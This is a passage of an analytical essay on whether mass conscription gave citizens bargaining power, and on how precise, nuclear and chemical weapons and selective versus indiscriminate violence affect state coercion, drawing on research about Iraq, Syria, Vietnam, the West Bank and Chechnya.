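The ranges in the last two rows come from using different sets of control variables, such as population, income and political regime. The railway estimates for army size are fairly stable. Controlling for track length removes most of the jump in army size after 1859, as one would expect if railways had caused it. The estimates would overstate the importance of railways if governments that wanted big armies built more track, but Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war usually took over existing lines and influenced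 their routes rather than building more track. Britain provides another check, because trains help an army much more than a navy. Between 1813 and 1917, both wartime years, the British navy grew by a little more than 150 percent and the army by 1,231 percent.

The missile estimates are much less reliable. The largest one, a reduction of 3.7 million soldiers, exceeds the average wartime army of the twentieth century, so it makes sense only relative to the even larger armies that the upward trend would have produced. The link between missiles and smaller armies disappears when the two world wars are excluded. Few great powers fought wars after 1970, and Onorato and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out some other cause of both missiles and smaller armies. Rising incomes might be one, since soldiers become more expensive relative to equipment as a country gets richer. The calculations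 control for income, but too few countries had missiles to fully separate the two effects.

These data also cannot separate the effect of precision from that of nuclear weapons. Onorato and colleagues got similar results when they replaced cruise missiles with possession of nuclear weapons or the number of warheads, and when they moved the 1970 date back to 1957, the year of the first operational intercontinental ballistic missile. Britain was the only country with an unbroken annual series for the whole period of interest. A statistical procedure that looks for sudden changes without being given dates found them in the British series in 1914 and 1954. The 1954 change came two years after Britain's first nuclear test and well before effective cruise missiles, though it also followed the end of the Korean War.

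Britain replaced soldiers with nuclear weapons, and its 1957 defence white paper made the link explicit. The government decided to rely more on its nuclear deterrent, stop calling up conscripts after 1960 and cut the armed forces from about 690,000 to 375,000. But Russia, Israel and North Korea have both nuclear weapons and conscription, and Onorato and colleagues found no clear link between cruise missiles and the end of conscription.

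### What soldiers got in return

A smaller army matters to this argument only if soldiers had been getting something in return for their service. Rights might also make people more willing to fight. In Onorato and colleagues' data, countries with competitive elections in which at least half of adult men could vote had about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in the military during wars. That difference is large relative to the twentieth-century average of 3.4 percent, but it doesn't show whether service led to rights or rights led more people to serve.

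The order of events helps a little. The table below compares Onorato and colleagues' dates for universal conscription with the dates when all or nearly all men could vote for a national parliament. They call conscription universal if property owners were not exempt and nobody could pay for a replacement.

| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1871 |
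| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905 (and briefly in 1793–94) | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 |

The top four countries introduced universal male conscription between 39 and 58 years before all men could vote. France gave all men the vote first. The United States gave nearly all white men the vote before its Civil War and introduced universal conscription in 1917, but southern states kept most black men from voting until 1965. China has had universal conscription since 1953 without competitive national elections. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without being conscripted.

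Italy and Britain fit the bargain best. Italy's 1912 law gave the vote at 21 to men who had done military service, while illiterate men who had not served had to wait until 30. Britain's 1918 reform enfranchised the roughly four in ten men who could not previously vote, and let men who had served in the war vote at 19, two years earlier than other men. So lawmakers sometimes treated service as a reason to grant political rights. The longer delays elsewhere suggest that a ruler could use a population's soldiers for decades without extending the vote, much as the landlord in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model could use a more valuable peasant without paying more.

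Mass armies may have brought higher taxes on the rich more readily than they brought votes. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, two of the three researchers who counted the armies, found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries that mobilised for the First World War raised their top income tax rates much more than countries that stayed out. The top American rate, for example, rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Their explanation is that people thought it unfair to conscript poor men's lives while leaving rich men's wealth alone. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), by the same researchers, followed inheritance taxes in 19 countries over almost two centuries and found that mass mobilisation predicted higher taxes on large estates, while extending the vote had little effect.

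Rulers can also reward soldiers with schools and public services. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni model this choice in *Nation-Building, Nationalism and Wars* (2020). When armies were small, elites could hire mercenaries and keep most of the tax revenue. Mass armies needed ordinary people to put up with war, so elites took less for themselves and provided more public goods. They also tried to make the population more alike, through a common language and schooling, so that people would care about the state's survival. Governments could pursue the same aim with hostile propaganda about the enemy, which costs much less than a school or a hospital. Rulers who depend heavily on the population for soldiers can therefore motivate people partly through patriotism instead of public services.

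Onorato and colleagues' results fit this account in one respect. They used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, on the theory that states create national loyalty through mass schooling. Literacy did not predict larger armies by itself, but it did in countries with large railway networks. National feeling may have made men willing to fight, but a government had to be able to feed millions of men before it could use them as soldiers.

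### Gunpowder without democracy

This also helps answer an objection raised in the replies to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, that democracy took a long time to follow the weapons that had beaten the mounted knight by about 1500. The delay is hard to explain if guns give ordinary people power because they are easy to use. But for three centuries after 1600, great powers at war had on average less than 2 percent of their people under arms. They could fill the ranks with very poor men and punish deserters severely, or hire foreigners. Foreigners made up about half of the Dutch army in the seventeenth century, and over four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several important battles late in the Thirty Years War. Rulers who needed so few soldiers, and could hire them abroad, did not need much from the rest of their people.

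The French Revolution, the usual exception, mobilized fewer men than its reputation suggests. France had 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice its previous peak in 1747, but the share of the population under arms rose by only about 60 percent. Within a year that share had fallen back to levels normal earlier in the century. Napoleon then went back to letting rich men buy replacements. The French army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large as his army of 1812.

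Another reply to the post proposed that democracy arises from soldiers who are hard to replace. Power goes to a well-trained class of fighters if it is too large for a ruler to bargain with each member and rich enough to organise. The heavy infantry of ancient Athens made up much of its voting public, whereas chariots kept power in a few hands because few people could afford them. A further reply added that Athens depended on its warships and therefore on skilled rowers from the middle and lower classes. This account explains Athens better than a theory about cheap weapons does. It explains Britain in 1918 less well, because the men who gained the vote then included conscripts with a few months' training.

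Even the improved version of the story explains only part of the spread of voting. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 with a volunteer army, and the United States did so before 1859 with a very small one. Mass armies gave subjects bargaining power, but taxpayers and workers had bargained successfully without them. The end of mass armies is therefore less likely to take political rights away by itself.

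### Gas against villages and cities

Weapons of mass destruction could also have changed the bargain more directly, by giving rulers a new way to coerce their subjects. Some governments have used poison gas on their own people, but none has used a nuclear weapon that way.

According to Human Rights Watch, Iraq became the first government in history to attack its own civilians with chemical weapons in April 1987. Kurdish rebels controlled much of the northern countryside, and the government held only the towns, resettlement camps and main roads there. Researchers have documented at least forty chemical attacks on Kurdish targets in the eighteen months that followed. The largest, on the town of Halabja in March 1988, killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people.

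Most victims of the wider 1988 campaign, which the government called Anfal, did not die from gas. Each stage usually began with chemical attacks from the air. Soldiers and a pro-government Kurdish militia then surrounded the area, looted and demolished the villages, and trucked the inhabitants away. The campaign killed at least 50,000 and possibly 100,000 noncombatants, many of whom were shot after capture. Gas was much deadlier to villagers than to the rebels, some of whom had masks. It terrified people into leaving their homes, but the government still needed thousands of men to find, hold and kill them. Some members of the Kurdish militia disobeyed and saved thousands of lives by hiding people or helping them through army lines.

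The Iraqi government had much information about its victims. It held a census in October 1987 and told people in the prohibited areas to move to guarded camps or lose their citizenship. Officials compiled files on the families of individual rebels, then expelled women, children and elderly people from government-held towns to share their relatives' fate. Inside the prohibited areas, the government ordered the execution of captured people between 15 and 70, whatever they had done. Good records therefore do not guarantee discriminate coercion, because a ruler can use them to identify members of a condemned group as easily as to spare those who obey. The government also lured fugitives out of hiding with false offers of amnesty, so people could no longer trust that obeying a later threat would keep them safe.

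Anfal defeated the rebels, and by late August 1988 the army had cleared the last area held by the main rebel party. But the campaign also ruined the population's economic value to the state. The three Kurdish provinces had produced half of Iraq's farm output, and Anfal destroyed about 2,000 villages and most of the rural economy. Iraq could absorb the loss because it lived largely on oil, and Esteban and colleagues' model predicts mass killing under that condition.

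The result did not last, either. In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, both the Kurdish north and the Shiite south revolted. According to Human Rights Watch's *Endless Torment* (1992), past atrocities helped to explain why so many people joined the revolt and why so many fled when it failed. By the following year, about three million people, most of them Kurds, lived in a rebel-held zone under some allied protection. The revolt suggests that fear lasted only while the government looked strong. It does not prove that gas had failed to frighten people, because the government might have kept the north if there had been no war over Kuwait.

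Iraq also used gas during that revolt. The Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iraq Used Sarin in 1991* describes how American investigators concluded that helicopters had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on Shiite rebels near Karbala. The attack appears to have largely failed, and the government turned to tear gas. Even when it was closest to falling, the regime still depended on soldiers who would obey. Loyal troops put the revolt down by firing into residential areas, searching from house to house and shooting young men.

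### Syria, where gas helped

Syria is a harder case for the view that indiscriminate weapons always backfire. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) confirmed 336 chemical attacks between 2012 and 2018 and attributed 98 percent of them to Bashar al-Assad's government. By May 2020, GPPi, the Berlin institute that published their study, had confirmed 349 of 519 reported attacks. Most involved chlorine, which kills far fewer people than nerve agents. Medical workers and rescuers counted 188 direct deaths from chlorine and treated more than 5,000 people.

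The government did not aim this gas mainly at fighters. During the rebels' 2015 offensive in Idlib province, it carried out 58 chlorine attacks, only three of them on places the two sides were contesting. As its troops retreated, its helicopters kept attacking towns several settlements behind the front. Schneider and Lütkefend see this as collective punishment by a government short of men and money, meant to make life in rebel areas unbearable so that people would leave or turn against the rebels.

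The Syrian government's bombing of opposition areas worked to a considerable extent. Half to two-thirds of Syria's people had left their homes by 2019, most of them from areas beyond government control but within reach of its aircraft and artillery. In a survey of refugees in Turkey, people who had lost homes to barrel bombs, crude explosives dropped from helicopters, were less likely than others to support the opposition, and many rejected every armed group. In another survey, up to 71 percent of refugees from neighbourhoods that had suffered violence would accept a compromise with the government, compared with 35 percent from untouched areas. Surveys of refugees leave out people who reacted to bombing by joining the rebels, so they probably overstate how well it worked. But rebel commanders told Schneider and Lütkefend that their failure to protect civilians had hurt them more than their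 losses on the ground.

In April 2018, after years of siege, the city of Douma surrendered one day after a chlorine attack that killed at least 43 people. Residents had already risked their lives to demonstrate for a settlement, and the attack increased the pressure to accept one. Gas was only one cause of the surrender. Local rescuers counted 19 chlorine attacks in the surrounding district, compared with more than 23,000 projectiles of every kind. But gas also frightened people who were not exposed to it, because they remembered a deadly sarin attack in the district in 2013.

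Douma also had rebel groups and a negotiating committee that could surrender for everyone, so the threat could come with an assurance, as Schelling thought it had at Hiroshima. But the assurance was poor. Across the whole district, 67,680 people left for the rebel-held north rather than live under Assad, and the government sent about twice as many to camps. The government regained the territory but lost much of its population, which left it with fewer people to tax or conscript. Many of the people Assad drove out went to the rebel-held north, where the offensive that overthrew him began in 2024.

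### Poison for one person

South Africa's chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, began in 1981, when the white minority government faced growing resistance at home and was fighting in Angola. Its official aims included crowd control and protection against chemical attack. According to Gould and Folb's *Project Coast*, in practice it concentrated on making poisons to assassinate the state's enemies. Gould (2006), in *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995*, writes that one man, the military doctor Wouter Basson, drove the programme.

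A poison meant for one activist is legally and historically classed with weapons of mass destruction, but a ruler who uses it is practising selective violence. The sixth premise therefore compares ways of using force, and only loosely compares kinds of weapon. Secrecy also made these poisons less useful for coercion. A killing that looks like a natural death removes an opponent without warning others, and if people learn the truth, the state loses the secrecy it wanted. The programme, which did not prevent the end of apartheid in 1994, ran through front companies and personal connections outside normal political and financial controls, so the government could not easily tell what it was getting for its money.

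Most research assumed that states acquire chemical and biological weapons because of foreign threats. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz uses Iraq and South Africa to argue that authoritarian rulers also think about coups, insurgencies and domestic rivals, and that outsiders who overlook this may choose the wrong methods of deterrence (abstract of *Regime Security*, reprinted in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents*, 2013). A ruler who fears a coup and distrusts his army would want a weapon that a small loyal unit can operate. Koblentz's theory explains why he would want it, but not whether he could govern with it. In Iraq and Syria, gas mostly emptied places that the government could not control.

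### Nuclear threats rarely get people to do things

Nuclear weapons are even less suited to governing, and they have also been disappointing as a means of coercing other states. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. States with nuclear weapons were no more likely to get their way than states without them.

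Sechser and Fuhrmann's claim is about demands for something new, such as a piece of territory or a change of policy, and they do not deny that nuclear weapons deter attacks. A nuclear weapon can't seize territory without ruining it, and using one over a modest demand would bring the user enormous harm for little gain. The target knows this and may refuse. Some researchers disagree. Matthew Kroenig, for instance, found in the same year that the side with more warheads was more likely to win a crisis between nuclear powers. Counting threats also misses some successes, because a weak state may give in before a nuclear power threatens it.

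The same difficulty would be worse for a ruler threatening subjects, because the demands are smaller, such as paying a tax or ending a strike, and the destruction would fall on the ruler's own workers and cities. The Soviet government had tens of thousands of warheads in 1991, but it could not use them to end miners' strikes or to stop Lithuania and the other republics from leaving, and the state dissolved. South Africa had built six nuclear bombs, and it dismantled them shortly before handing power to the majority.

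### War without the citizens' consent

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons took away citizens' power to withhold consent to war, because they let one person kill millions of foreigners without asking the population for anything. She cites Richard Nixon, who told members of Congress in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and, 25 minutes later, millions of people would be dead. In earlier wars, a president needed Congress to declare war, taxpayers to fund it and huge numbers of soldiers to cooperate. Soldiers could refuse to enlist, desert or turn back, so they gave or withheld consent many times. A missile crew of a few people doesn't provide the same protection. Scarry believes the American constitution established this protection through Congress's power to declare war and the right to bear arms, which she reads as spreading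 military power across the whole population.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a related argument in *Bounding Power* (2007). Republics stay free by dividing power, he argues, but a nuclear attack may leave only minutes to respond, so states have let one leader decide how to respond. Deudney considers this a form of despotism, even where the rest of the government remains democratic. He sees the speed of nuclear weapons, as well as their destructive power, as a threat to freedom.

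Both are right that citizens lost much of their ability to stop a particular kind of war, which the sixth premise leaves out. Britain's 1957 decision shows that a government needed fewer of them as a result. The bomb reduced part of a population's strategic value, because a ruler who could deter invasion with warheads gained less from having millions of potential soldiers. Any bargaining power that came from military service should have shrunk too.

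The loss was smaller than one might conclude from Scarry's argument, because nuclear powers kept fighting wars that required soldiers. The United States sent conscripts to Vietnam two decades after Hiroshima. In 1971, during the war, it lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, partly because supporters argued that men old enough to fight were old enough to vote. It ended the draft in 1973, after years of resistance.

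The number of democracies rose sharply between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, even though the great powers kept much smaller armies than in the world wars. This is evidence against the theory that citizens could vote only because rulers needed them as soldiers, which implies that the vote should have become less secure after conscription ended. Taxes on the rich fit the theory better. The top American income tax rate fell from 94 percent in 1944 to 28 percent by 1988. Scheve and Stasavage think the end of mass mobilisation removed the strongest argument for high rates, although economic ideas and competition between countries also changed over those years. Governments may find it easier to cut a tax than to take away the vote, since people can use their votes to protect their right to vote.

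Nuclear weapons reduced what rulers needed from their subjects, but left subjects' other sources of bargaining power intact. Workers could still strike, taxpayers could still evade, and police could still refuse to shoot. Cheaper discriminate coercion would weaken these sources by making it less likely that people can organise and refuse together. Subjects could then demand fewer concessions in return for what rulers still need from them.

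The historical record therefore supports the sixth premise much more strongly for life inside a country than for decisions about war. Precision weapons affect both. Cruise missiles replace soldiers abroad, as nuclear missiles do, which is one reason the army data can't be used to separate the effects of the two. A small armed drone might also reach a particular person at home.

### A weapon that governments actually use

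In *Why Drones Are More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), Richard Falk argues that drones threaten international law and world order more than nuclear weapons do. He does not claim that a drone strike could do as much damage as a nuclear war. Deterrence, treaties against proliferation and a long habit of non-use restrain nuclear weapons, but no comparable restraint applies to drones. Governments use drones regularly, often inside countries with which they are not at war, and each use weakens the rules about whom a state may kill and where. Many more governments can also afford drones than nuclear weapons.

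Falk's reasoning applies fairly well to rulers and subjects. A punishment that a government carries out every month is more credible than one it has never carried out. It also does less damage each time, which makes it easier to repeat and to defend in public. But the weapon used more often is not necessarily the greater danger overall. Even a small yearly chance of nuclear war could mean more expected deaths than a great many drone strikes. Scarry's complaint would also stand if nobody ever launched a missile, because the president would still have the power to launch one alone.

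## Wartime studies of selective and indiscriminate violence

The ability to punish people every month is of little use to a government unless punishment makes them obey. The third premise is that people obey when force targets individuals and resist when it is indiscriminate. Civil wars and occupations offer the best evidence, because armies have used both kinds of violence and sometimes kept detailed records. They are also a hard test of the premise, because a frightened villager in a civil war can join the other side.

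### Why informers need protection

In *The Logic of Violence*, Kalyvas uses his point that informers need protection to predict where selective violence happens. People might denounce a guerrilla out of conviction, for a reward or to settle an old quarrel, but most will keep quiet if the rebels or the guerrilla's relatives can take revenge.

Suppose a villager would gain 10 from denouncing someone and lose 50 if it led to revenge (the numbers are invented). The villager will talk only if the chance of revenge is below one in five. That chance is close to zero where the army has complete control, but hardly anyone there still works for the rebels, leaving few people to denounce. Many people help the rebels where the two sides are evenly matched, but naming them is too dangerous. Kalyvas therefore expects most selective violence where one side dominates but the other can still get in, and little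 where control is most evenly contested. He tested this on villages in the Greek civil war of the 1940s, and the theory accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in violence among them.

The political scientist Laia Balcells objected that a side in full control of an area also has reasons to investigate civilians, which should lead to violence there too. Her objection matters for peacetime, when a government normally has full control.

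Because selective violence depends on informers, a village can block it by staying silent. Villagers can also denounce innocent rivals, so violence that an army intends to be selective may still hit the wrong people.

### What sensors can and cannot replace

Kalyvas expects informers in contested or enemy-held areas to stay silent for fear of revenge. If sensors and data, such as cameras and phone records, replace informers, an army can identify people in those areas, and selective violence should spread there. Syria's internet shutdowns help to test this prediction. Villagers would also no longer be able to protect anyone by staying silent, though they might be worth as much to the ruler as before.

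Informers often know things that sensors miss. A phone record may show that a shopkeeper called a rebel commander, but not whether he was offering help or being forced to pay protection money. If an army punishes everyone whose calls fit a pattern, it relies on guilt by association, which Kalyvas counts as indiscriminate however advanced the software is. Drone strikes can raise the same problem when the operators do not know the target's name.

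Control also protects people who obey, which sensors cannot do. Suppose a farmer stops feeding the rebels because a drone might see him. If the rebels then kill him for stopping, his neighbours will see that obeying was a mistake. Only police or soldiers nearby can prevent such killings. A ruler with no armed rival doesn't have this problem, so cheap surveillance may help an established police state more than an army fighting an insurgency.

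### Bombed hamlets in Vietnam

The United States fought the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, with very imprecise bombing. Half of the bombs from one common aircraft, the F-105, landed more than 447 feet from their targets. Leaflets showed villagers a picture of a flattened village with the warning, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this". Another leaflet told people to protect themselves by asking the Viet Cong to leave, but unarmed farmers could hardly force them out. The threat therefore came with an assurance of safety, but no individual could secure that safety by obeying.

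Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, tracked who controlled more than 10,000 hamlets between July and December 1969. American advisers had rated each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full insurgent control. The researchers combined these ratings with pilots' reports and counted a hamlet as bombed if an air attack in September fell within two kilometres of its centre.

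Aircraft mostly bombed places that the insurgents already held, so the researchers compared hamlets that had the same rating in July. Among hamlets under full insurgent control, 74 percent of those bombed remained so in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control, about 39 percent of those bombed became contested or went over to the government, compared with nearly 50 percent of those not bombed. The government fared worse in bombed hamlets than in unbombed ones in all five starting categories, although in two of them the difference could have been due to chance.

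The Americans might also have bombed hamlets they were about to lose anyway. Kocher and colleagues therefore matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones of similar size, wealth, terrain and earlier control, and again found that bombing helped the insurgents. They also tried an instrumental variable, something that affects bombing but should affect later control only through bombing. Their instrument was insurgent control in July and August, holding control in September constant. This instrument is hard to accept, because a longer history of insurgent control probably helps the insurgents in other ways. One version of the estimate implies that bombing moved a hamlet by 9 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so the method probably measures something besides the effect of bombing.

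Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, criticise that instrument and use a much better one. From 1969, a mainframe computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score, which air force planners considered when they allocated strikes. The computer rounded the components of the score to whole numbers, so 4.49 became 4 and 4.51 became 5, and planners never saw the unrounded figures. Two nearly identical hamlets could therefore get different final scores.

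Rounding the computer's scores created a natural experiment. Hamlets just below and just above a rounding threshold had been alike beforehand, but in the next quarter, falling just below it raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes by 5.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 28 percent. During a 1969 trial, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody passed them on, falling below the threshold made no difference.

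The table gives the estimated effect of going from no strikes to the average level of strikes, over the period until American forces withdrew.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
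| Access to primary school | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

These estimates are imprecise. The true increase in guerrilla squads could plausibly be from 5 to 49 points, and the increase in attacks could be zero. But the results are consistent in direction, and opinion surveys and military records show similar patterns. The guerrilla squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself, so the increase in squads doesn't just reflect units moving in from elsewhere. Some American strategists had hoped that bombing would drive people into cities, where the government could control them, but few left. Bombing also lowered a hamlet's next security score, which led to more bombing.

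The findings apply to strikes based on little intelligence. When planners had detailed information about an important target, they would have bombed it regardless of the score, so the rounding doesn't help measure the effects of those strikes. Better information might have produced better results, but the study can't test this.

Dell and Querubin's second comparison comes closer to testing this. It covers hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Marines, on one side, placed small units in villages, worked with local security forces and built schools and clinics, while the US Army, on the other, relied on heavy firepower and large raids. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there thought better of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. Villagers could tell the Marines who the guerrillas were, and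 the Marines could protect informants, in line with Kalyvas's theory. But the Marines also provided services, so better targeting may not explain the difference.

### Demolished homes in the West Bank and Gaza

The bombing studies show the effects of force that could not discriminate between individuals. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor 2015) compares two house demolition policies that the Israeli army used during the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005. In punitive demolitions, the army destroyed or sealed the homes of suicide attackers and of people it suspected of involvement in attacks. In precautionary demolitions, it destroyed houses because of their location, such as near the Egyptian border or beside a road that settlers used, regardless of who lived there.

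The researchers had data on 628 punitive demolitions over the whole period, 1,172 precautionary demolitions in 2004 and 2005, and the home districts of 150 suicide attackers. They looked at how many attackers came from a district in the month after demolitions there. They controlled for lasting differences between districts and for changes in violence from year to year. Without those controls, punitive demolitions appear to be associated with more attacks, because violent districts had more of both.

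Each additional punitive demolition reduced the number of attackers from the district in the following month by about 6 percent, while each additional precautionary demolition increased it by about 5 percent. The study's best-known figures, a fall of 11.7 percent and a rise of 48.7 percent, differ mostly because the first is for two additional punitive demolitions and the second is for eight additional precautionary ones. Curfews, which punish a whole town, were also followed by more attackers.

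The deterrent effect faded after about a month, and demolitions in one district had no clear effect in others. The average district produced about 0.15 attackers a month, so at that rate the army would have had to demolish more than a hundred homes to prevent one attack. The true number was probably lower, because the army demolished more homes in districts that produced more attackers.

The evidence that precautionary demolitions backfired is weaker. It depends on leaving out Rafah, a border town where the army demolished 619 houses in 2004, and it is not statistically clear when the researchers look at towns instead of districts. Almost all precautionary demolitions took place in Gaza, so the two policies also differed in location.

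Benmelech and colleagues call punitive demolitions selective because the army chose each house for what someone connected with it had done or was suspected of doing. But each demolition displaced six or seven people on average, and a suicide attacker was already dead by the time of the demolition. The punishment fell on relatives, so it was at least partly indiscriminate by Kalyvas's definition. Human rights organisations told Israel's Supreme Court that the policy was a war crime because it punished innocent people for what others had done.

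But relatives could sometimes do something about the threat. Udi Shani, the general who led an Israeli review of the policy, told The New Republic that most of the security professionals wanted to continue it because they had seen families turn in would-be attackers. His committee opposed it, partly for moral reasons and because of how it looked to the public. If the security professionals were right, a well-aimed threat can create informers as well as depend on them. It can do so by punishing innocent people who are close to a potential attacker.

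### Random shelling in Chechnya

In Chechnya, indiscriminate force seems to have worked, at least for a while. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people and wounded 368.

The strikes came from two bases. Shali accounted for 71 percent of the shelling and followed a Russian practice of firing at random times, for varying durations, without evidence of enemy movement. The aim was to make movement dangerous for rebels. At the other base, Khankala, the shelling resulted mainly from drunkenness and accidents. One Russian commander said that soldiers got drunk, fired a few shells, claimed combat pay and got drunk again. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that the Russians were choosing villages where rebel attacks were about to decline.

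Of the 147 settlements within range, the Russians shelled 73. Lyall matched each strike with an unshelled village similar to the target in population, poverty, terrain, nearby Russian bases, earlier rebel attacks and earlier Russian raids. In the shelled villages, the average number of rebel attacks fell from 2.11 in the 90 days before a strike to 1.50 in the 90 days after it. In the comparison villages, it fell from 2.15 to 2.05. Attacks therefore fell further in the shelled villages, by about half an attack per strike, a reduction of 24 percent. Strikes that killed people were not followed by more attacks than strikes that killed no one.

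Across all the strikes, this amounts to about 81 fewer attacks, with a plausible range of 28 to 136. Lyall notes that most earlier theories and studies had concluded that such violence was highly counterproductive, so this result seriously challenges the third premise. Armies have less need to identify insurgents if drunk soldiers firing at random can suppress an insurgency.

He suggests two explanations. Heavy violence can destroy the food, money and shelter on which rebels depend. Even limited violence may turn villagers against the rebels by showing that the rebels can't protect anyone, and villagers may then press them to stop attacking from nearby. But the second explanation fits poorly with one piece of his own evidence, a village leader's statement that the soldiers fired every time they got drunk. Villagers who believed this had little reason to think that getting rid of the rebels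 would stop the shelling.

The comparison villages also faced violence. Russian troops regularly surrounded villages across Chechnya and searched them for rebels, and these raids often led to disappearances and killings. Matching made the number of recent raids similar in both groups, so the study measures the effect of adding shelling to an already brutal campaign. It cannot show what would have happened if the Russians had treated civilians well.

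### Why Vietnam and Chechnya might differ

The studies measured different things. Kocher and colleagues point out that insurgents may launch few attacks in a place because they already control it completely, so a fall in attacks does not necessarily mean that the government is winning. Shelling in Chechnya could have reduced attacks while leaving the rebels' hold on a village unchanged, or even strengthening it. The Vietnamese results on attacks are less certain than those on guerrilla squads and political organisation.

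The insurgents also differed. In 2000, Chechnya had about 70 to 80 rebel groups of 10 to 25 fighters, mostly organised by village and dependent on local people. Villagers might have been able to restrain fighters who were their relatives and neighbours. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, so a single village had much less influence over them. If this difference explains the results, bombing whole communities works better when they can control the people fighting in their name, much as a threat against a city works better when the city has a government that can surrender.

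Chechen rebels were also becoming weaker. One observer estimated that 500 to 750 active fighters remained in 2005, down from 10,000 to 12,000 at the start of the war. Kalyvas allows that indiscriminate violence can succeed when the other side is too weak to protect civilians, because joining that side then offers no safety. Lyall replies that the violence itself may have caused the weakness. Both explanations could be true, and Lyall's data cover too few rebel groups to settle the question.

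Delayed retaliation does not by itself explain why the results from Chechnya and Vietnam differ. Ninety days is a short period in a society with strong traditions of revenge, like Chechnya, and anger may take longer to turn into violence. But bombing in Vietnam had already made hamlets less secure by the following quarter, and there would have to be a reason that Chechens took longer to respond.

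One possible answer is that the Chechens fought back somewhere else. *Random or Retributive?*, by Emil Souleimanov and Siroky, draws on ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005. It accepts that random shelling and deliberate reprisals both reduced rebel activity in the short term in the places they hit. But it argues that this does not make them effective, because retaliation can come later or in another place, which earlier research had neglected. A man who wants revenge but doesn't want his family shelled again has good reason to wait and to attack elsewhere. Lyall had considered this possibility and thought it limited, since rebels rarely fought outside their own districts and could not predict which villages would be safe.

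Later studies disagree, but more of them find that indiscriminate violence strengthens resistance than find that it weakens it. *Bombing to Lose?*, a later paper by the same researcher as the Chechen study, found the opposite result in Afghanistan, where air strikes were followed by more insurgent attacks for at least 90 days. Civilian casualties did not explain the increase, and the paper suggests that the insurgents were trying to protect their reputation for resolve. Indiscriminate violence therefore seems risky, because its effect depends heavily on the enemy.

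The evidence for selective violence is less direct. Of these studies, only the one on house demolitions measures the effect of an army punishing people for a particular person's actions, and it finds that the demolitions modestly reduced one kind of attack for about a month. The third premise is therefore better supported on indiscriminate violence than on selective violence.

### Does an occupier still need consent?

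Even perfect information about who resists would not make everyone else cooperate, as one reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* objected. That reader thought persuading people to go along is the hardest part of an occupation. Police can arrest a saboteur, but they can't easily make an engineer report a fault or a clerk process a tax return honestly. A state depends on millions of such acts every day, and people can withhold them in ways that look like laziness or bad luck.

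Dell and Querubin cite the political scientist James Scott, who argued that people have many ways to undermine a state they do not support without joining a rebellion. The Vietnamese results fit his argument. Where bombing increased, local governments collected taxes less often and fewer people took part in the organisations that the state wanted them to join. The population lost strategic value because the government was getting less from the same people. But bombing punished the obedient along with everyone else, so the results don't show whether people would also have withheld cooperation from a government that punished only those who resisted.

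Kalyvas argues instead that people often collaborate with whoever controls their area, whatever they privately think, because only that side can protect or punish them. Control may then produce support instead of requiring it. Peter Liberman makes an economic version of this case in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), arguing that ruthless occupiers have profitably exploited industrial economies. His examples include Nazi Germany, which extracted a great deal from Western Europe during the Second World War.

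Germany could do this with relatively few of its own people because existing officials, police forces and companies in the occupied countries mostly kept working. It needed these organisations to function, but it did not need most people to approve. An occupier may therefore need only routine compliance rather than consent, and a ruler who can quickly identify the few officials who refuse will get that compliance more easily. Skilled work is still harder to force out of people, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest.

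The reply in the same discussion was that local people would have little strategic value to a ruler with mines and robots, who can do without their cooperation and only needs the neighbours not to attack. For such a ruler, evidence on the number of attacks in Chechnya is a better guide than evidence on tax collection in Vietnam, and even crude violence might look worthwhile.

People whose labour a ruler hardly needs could still have bargaining power if they were able to stop a mine from operating. One reader argued that insurgents can choose where to strike, so a ruler must guard every road, power line and pipeline, and may find it cheaper to make a deal. In Nigeria's oil-producing Niger Delta, for example, militants attacked pipelines and kidnapped oil workers for years, cutting production sharply. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty with monthly payments to fighters who gave up their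 weapons. It made the offer because they could disrupt oil production, even though it hardly needed their labour.

Precise force threatens this kind of bargaining power most directly. If sensors could reliably identify the few people who cut a pipeline, and police or drones could reach them, the government would have less reason to pay. Residents whose work the ruler does not need might then have nothing left to bargain with.

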